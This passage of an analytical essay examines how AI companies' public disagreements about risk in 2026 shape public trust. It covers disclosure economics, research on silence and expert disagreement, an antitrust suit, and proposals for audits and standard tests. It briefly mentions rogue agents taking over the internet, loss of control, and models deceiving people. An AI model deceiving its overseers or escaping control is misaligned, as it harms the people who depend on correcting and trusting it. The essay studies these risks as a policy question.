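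Few people will read 319 pages before asking a chatbot a question. Even Mowshowitz skips some of them, and notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of a card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks exactly as one would expect. Still, one attentive reader was enough to find the hidden safeguard, and everyone who used Fable 5 for that kind of work could benefit. Publishing this way works less well for dull facts, such as a slightly higher rate of factual errors, than for surprising ones that other people will pass on. A developer that wanted users to know the dull facts would have to put them in the product itself.

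Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that rules of this kind burden small firms most, because they can't afford the lawyers and testers that large ones employ. This is a weak criticism of SB 53, because the law's heavier duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, and even the lighter ones apply only to models that cost a great deal to train. It would be a stronger criticism of a rule that made every developer write a full system card. Judging by the copied risk sections on Hugging Face, small developers would probably respond to such a rule by copying text from other cards. A shorter requirement might suit them better, such as naming the model they built on, linking to its card and reporting any tests they ran on their own changes. That would also depend on large developers publishing error rates for start-ups to pass on.

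## When AI firms disagree about the risks

Most people hear about AI risk from more than one company. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the largest AI firms argued publicly about how dangerous their technology is and whether to slow down, so people who took one firm's warning seriously soon heard another firm play it down. Anthropic started the argument and drew the harshest criticism.

### What each company says

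On September 9, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

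Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the other side. The argument resumed on November 30, when Amodei published a second essay and OpenAI published a statement.

In the table below, Anthropic's position comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and OpenAI's comes from its statement *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes more of that statement, along with Hassabis and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg and Huang.

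| Company | On severe risks | On slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, but the right choices can make the risks "very small" | Wants laws that limit the pace, but no pause |
| OpenAI | Even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding | Wants limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, but thinks it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI |
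| Google DeepMind | Humans must always control AI | Calls Amodei's direction correct, with details to settle |
| Microsoft | – | Sees "no path forward without regulation" |
| Meta | People won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so firms have reason to make them safe | Each firm should set its own pace |
| Nvidia | Companies can solve safety problems themselves | Firms should pause an unsafe product and otherwise "run as fast as they can" |

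Amodei's second essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. According to VandeHei and Allen, one of the speed limits is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, by several months to make it safe. He also opposes a race towards AI that improves itself, one of the dangerous developments Amodei most wants to slow. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang all accept that a company should hold back a model it finds unsafe. They disagree mainly about whether a company can be trusted to make that decision alone.

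### Facts, values and commercial interest

Part of the dispute is about facts. Zuckerberg predicts that customers will force companies to make AI safe because nobody wants an agent that disobeys them. This is plausible for faults that users notice. Customer pressure works much less well when the danger comes from the user, since a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers is doing what its user asked. Customers also can't press companies to fix a fault that stays hidden until it causes a disaster.

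Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits, but they also seem to disagree on the factual question of whether AI can be built safely. Amodei believes it can. Altman and Brockman doubt that people could control a vastly superior system even if its goals were right, so they propose limits on capability itself.

More discussion may not settle such questions. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 experts and skilled forecasters, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of very bad outcomes from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%.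 Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do. Suppose two executives both believe that a year's delay would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 3% to 2%. One may think the delay is obviously worthwhile, while the other may give more weight to the patients who would die waiting for new treatments. The companies' stated priorities differ in this way. OpenAI puts human "empowerment" first, while Huang told senators in December that America "must win the global AI competition" (Huang, 2026, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Amodei wants to slow down, but by no more than US companies' lead over China, because he thinks it would be worse for an authoritarian state to develop the technology first.

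Commercial interest could explain much of this, even if the firms don't sincerely disagree. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but all of the revenue for a start-up with $10 million.

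A law could exempt small developers, as California's does. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption would weaken the charge of regulatory capture but leave some of the danger.

The other companies also have interests. Nvidia sells the chips used to train models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Meta was still catching up in September and had reason to fear a freeze that kept its rivals ahead. By October its models had reached the frontier, and Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that this ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, because coordination fails if one party refuses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Anthropic proposed slowing the race, it was winning and was preparing to sell shares to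 the public.

Since every firm's position suits its business, motives are a poor guide to who is right. A firm's sacrifices are slightly better evidence. In September, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since let in embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Altman put off selling shares in OpenAI, citing safety work. These steps involve some sacrifice, but outsiders can't tell what the schedules would otherwise have been, and Meta also delayed a product while opposing a joint slowdown.

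Daring a firm to slow down alone is also a flawed test of its sincerity. If the other firms don't slow down too, the world is hardly safer and the slower firm loses customers. An executive could honestly believe that a slowdown is worthwhile only if the firms do it together.

### Why silence should expose the riskiest firm

Economists argue that the public should be able to learn the truth even from self-interested firms. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal what they know because buyers assume the worst about those who keep quiet. Economists usually call this unravelling.

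Suppose three firms have models that carry a 1%, 3% and 8% risk of a serious accident. The public knows the three risk levels, but not which firm has which.

| Firms that have disclosed | Risk the public assigns to a silent firm | Who gains most by disclosing next |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 3 + 8)/3 = 4% | The 1% firm |
| The 1% firm | (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5% | The 3% firm |
| The 1% and 3% firms | 8% | Nobody |

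While all three firms are silent, people assume each carries the average risk of 4%, so the 1% firm publishes its figure to show that it is safer. The estimate for the other two then rises to 5.5%, which leads the 3% firm to publish as well. Only the 8% firm is still silent, so people can infer its risk. All three risks become known without a law requiring disclosure, even if none of the firms is honest by nature.

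For this to work, each firm must know its own risk and be able to prove it easily, and the firms must all measure the same thing. The public must also know that the silent firm has a figure and take its silence as bad news. AI companies and their audiences meet almost none of these conditions.

### No common measure and no proof

A figure for "AI risk" means little until the firm says what might happen, by when and with which safeguards. If one firm's 1% is the risk per year and another's 8% covers everything up to 2100, the first firm is reporting the greater danger, because 1% a year adds up to about 52% over 74 years:

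$$1-0.99^{74}\approx 0.52$$

Small changes in a question's wording can affect experts' estimates of risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A different set of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from an inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

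Amodei also objects to treating the risk as a fixed number, like the odds on a roll of dice, because the risk depends on what companies and governments do. That is reasonable, but it means a firm's estimate includes a guess about its own future conduct and that of its rivals. Much of what Anthropic says concerns the whole industry. A listener can't tell from a warning that AI could escape human control whether Anthropic's models are safer than Meta's, but may well associate the danger with the company that mentioned it.

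The firms also can't prove their figures. In the example, the 8% firm could announce that its risk was 1%, and the public would have no reason to believe either firm. Experience wouldn't expose the lie quickly. If the figures are risks per decade, the 1% firm has a 99% chance of avoiding an accident for a decade and the 8% firm has a 92% chance, so a clean record barely distinguishes them.

The firms may not know their own risk. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that unravelling stops if the public can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or has none to report. A developer that has never tested for deception can truthfully say that it has no evidence of deception, and people who hear this may take it for good news.

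### How people react to silence

Even when proof is easy to give and everyone understands the measure, people aren't sceptical enough when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or withhold it, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more if the guess was higher. The first players showed high numbers and hid low ones, but the second players guessed too high when the first player withheld the number. They became more sceptical only when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been.

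Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake. Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics before its release, usually because it is bad. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the box office than their other features would predict. Viewers tended to be disappointed by these films. The studios may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but the disappointment suggests that many people hadn't taken the missing reviews as a warning.

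John, Barasz and Norton (2016) found the opposite in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*. Observers judged people who chose not to answer an embarrassing question more harshly than people who admitted to bad behaviour. The likely difference is that the observers saw the refusal, and people can be suspicious of silence when it is brought to their attention. A cinema-goer has to notice that a review is missing, and hardly anyone notices that an AI company hasn't published a test for deception.

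### When the frank firm looks more dangerous

If the public assumes that a silent firm is quite safe, the example turns out very differently. Suppose a share $s$ of the public reasons as Grossman and Milgrom expected, and everyone else has never thought about the matter and puts a silent firm's risk at 0.5%. While all three firms are silent, the average estimate for each is

$$4s+0.5(1-s)=0.5+3.5s.$$

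The 1% firm gains by disclosing its risk only if this average estimate is above 1, which requires more than one person in seven to be sceptical. After it discloses, the average estimate for the other two is $0.5+5s$, so the 3% firm follows only if more than half the public is sceptical. Otherwise, the process stops after one disclosure. If fewer than a tenth of people are sceptical and the 1% firm discloses anyway, it will look like the most dangerous of the three, although it is the safest.

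Anthropic's experience partly fits this. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce risks from AI, and a group of well-known scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It does not judge Meta or Nvidia similarly, although both oppose the slowdown that Anthropic wants. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center says it is challenging the gap between the company's safety "branding" and its conduct.

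The signatories disagree about the risk. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of building it faster. A few, such as Igor Babuschkin of River AI, run AI companies. They agree, however, that Anthropic doesn't behave as its warnings imply it should. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the organisers also cite the company's February decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

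So the signatories object more to apparent hypocrisy than to frankness, and research suggests that people react to the two differently. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) found that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a behaviour gives the false impression that the speaker avoids it. People did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned. Amodei makes this kind of admission when he writes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the race. It evidently didn't satisfy his critics, who may think that admitting the race is dangerous doesn't excuse taking part in it.

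Frankness also seems to have done Anthropic little harm. The day after the statement, the company sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Investors may care more about profit than safety, though, so the sale is weak evidence of whether they thought its models were safe. VandeHei and Allen took the companies' pleas for limits as a reason to believe them, because businesses rarely ask for limits. The reaction in Washington was less friendly. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability and that the message to them was "please shut up".

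Experiments on corporate crises tend to favour speaking first. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing Thunder*, found that people considered an organisation more credible if it revealed its own crisis than if someone else did. But both groups in that comparison learned the bad news. If a company expects its test results to stay secret unless it discloses them, the experiments on silence suggest that it may benefit from saying nothing. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra model shows that such secrets can leak, which makes silence riskier.

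None of this is a direct test. A direct test would require asking a random sample of people how dangerous they think Anthropic's and Meta's models are, with some of them first reading each company's statements about risk.

### Disagreement compared with a range

The same uncertainty seems to reduce trust more when it is expressed as disagreement. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, compared experiments on several kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement among scientists usually had negative effects on audiences, such as making the science seem less credible. Error ranges and probabilities mostly had positive effects or none, which fits the mild reaction to ranges around unemployment figures.

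Smithson's *Conflict Aversion* (1999) tested something close to the three-firm case. People preferred two experts who gave the same vague answer to two who gave precise but contradictory ones, and found the contradictory experts less believable. By analogy, the public might react better if two firms both said a risk was "between 1% and 8%" than if one said 1% and the other 8%, even though the overall uncertainty would be about the same.

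Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* that even modest disagreement among scientists lowered Americans' support for environmental rules. If the same is true of AI, opposition from Meta and Nvidia could weaken support for regulation, even though leaders at four other large companies had called for some form of it.

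How people explain a disagreement probably matters as well. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked Americans about disputes over 56 forecasts. People with little education or knowledge of the topic tended to blame incompetence. Those who thought they knew the topic well tended to blame financial or ideological bias, and the most educated and numerate tended to blame the complexity of the world. Bias is an easy explanation when AI companies disagree, since they have enormous sums at stake and their critics accuse them of it. People who accept that explanation may dismiss both the warnings and the reassurances.

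These studies are mostly about scientists rather than companies, and little research has looked at how the public reacts to disagreement about AI risk. The nearest evidence is about warnings without any disagreement. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. A useful follow-up would also show participants a company denying the risk.

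### The antitrust suit

Companies could reduce the confusion by agreeing on tests, terms or a common statement, but US competition law makes them cautious about any agreement. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

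The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to delay better models could harm customers much as a pact to produce less would. A good motive is a weak defence for such a pact. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept this as a reason for banning competitive bids.

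The subscribers still have to show there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself, because each may have decided independently. Three industry leaders who praise an essay within hours of its publication are expressing a common opinion, but that isn't the same as promising one another to slow down.

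Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote in September that the government should mediate or at least permit talks between the companies. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) quotes Sacks telling him to stop pretending that antitrust law needed suspending "so you can form a cartel". Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

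US courts largely protect companies that lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. AI firms therefore face less legal risk if they ask Congress to make everyone slow down than if they privately agree to do so, but asking Congress exposes them to the charge of regulatory capture. Even if the suit fails, cautious lawyers could advise executives not to endorse a rival's warning in public. People would then see the companies disagree without seeing much of what they agree on.

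### What might help

Agreeing on how to measure risk should be legally safer for AI firms than agreeing on how fast to develop AI, since shared measures help customers compare products. If every developer ran the same thousand tasks and counted the same behaviour as deception, a 2% deception rate would mean the same thing at each company. Common terms would also help, for instance if "low risk" always referred to the same range of probabilities over the same period.

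The choice of measure is difficult. OpenAI proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, notes that it refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ pieces of text that actually came next, then

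$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

A model that always gave the right piece of text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Outsiders could at least check this number if every model were scored on the same text in the same way. But perplexity measures ability rather than danger, and two equally able models could differ greatly in how often they deceive people. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

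Developers could also report the range of serious estimates, including their rivals', instead of only their own. Given how people react to open conflict, saying "outside evaluators put this risk between 1% and 8%" may lose less trust than arguing in public. But a range alone doesn't show where most of the estimates lie, so it is better to add, for example, that four of the five evaluators chose 2% or less. Adding a quotation from each side could undo the benefit. Koehler (2016) found in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that reading one comment from each side made people worse at telling strong expert agreement from weak agreement, even though they also saw the exact number of experts on each side.

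Outside auditors can address the lack of proof if they are independent. Sacks says METR, the research group Amodei suggested as an evaluator, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, which is closer to the arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

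A legal minimum for disclosure covers firms that would otherwise stay silent. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after the US made nutrition labels compulsory. Nearly all low-fat dressings had already carried labels voluntarily, but many fattier ones had not. After the change, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so buyers had not fully worked out that a missing label often meant a high fat content.

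But Polinsky and Shavell (2012) show in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that firms may investigate their products less if they must reveal whatever they find. A law on AI risk would therefore have to require companies to run tests as well as publish the results, as Amodei's first two principles seem meant to do. It could also require every developer to fill in the same public form and write "not tested" where it had run no test. People who compared two companies' forms would then see which tests each had not run, and people seem to judge silence much more harshly when they can see it.
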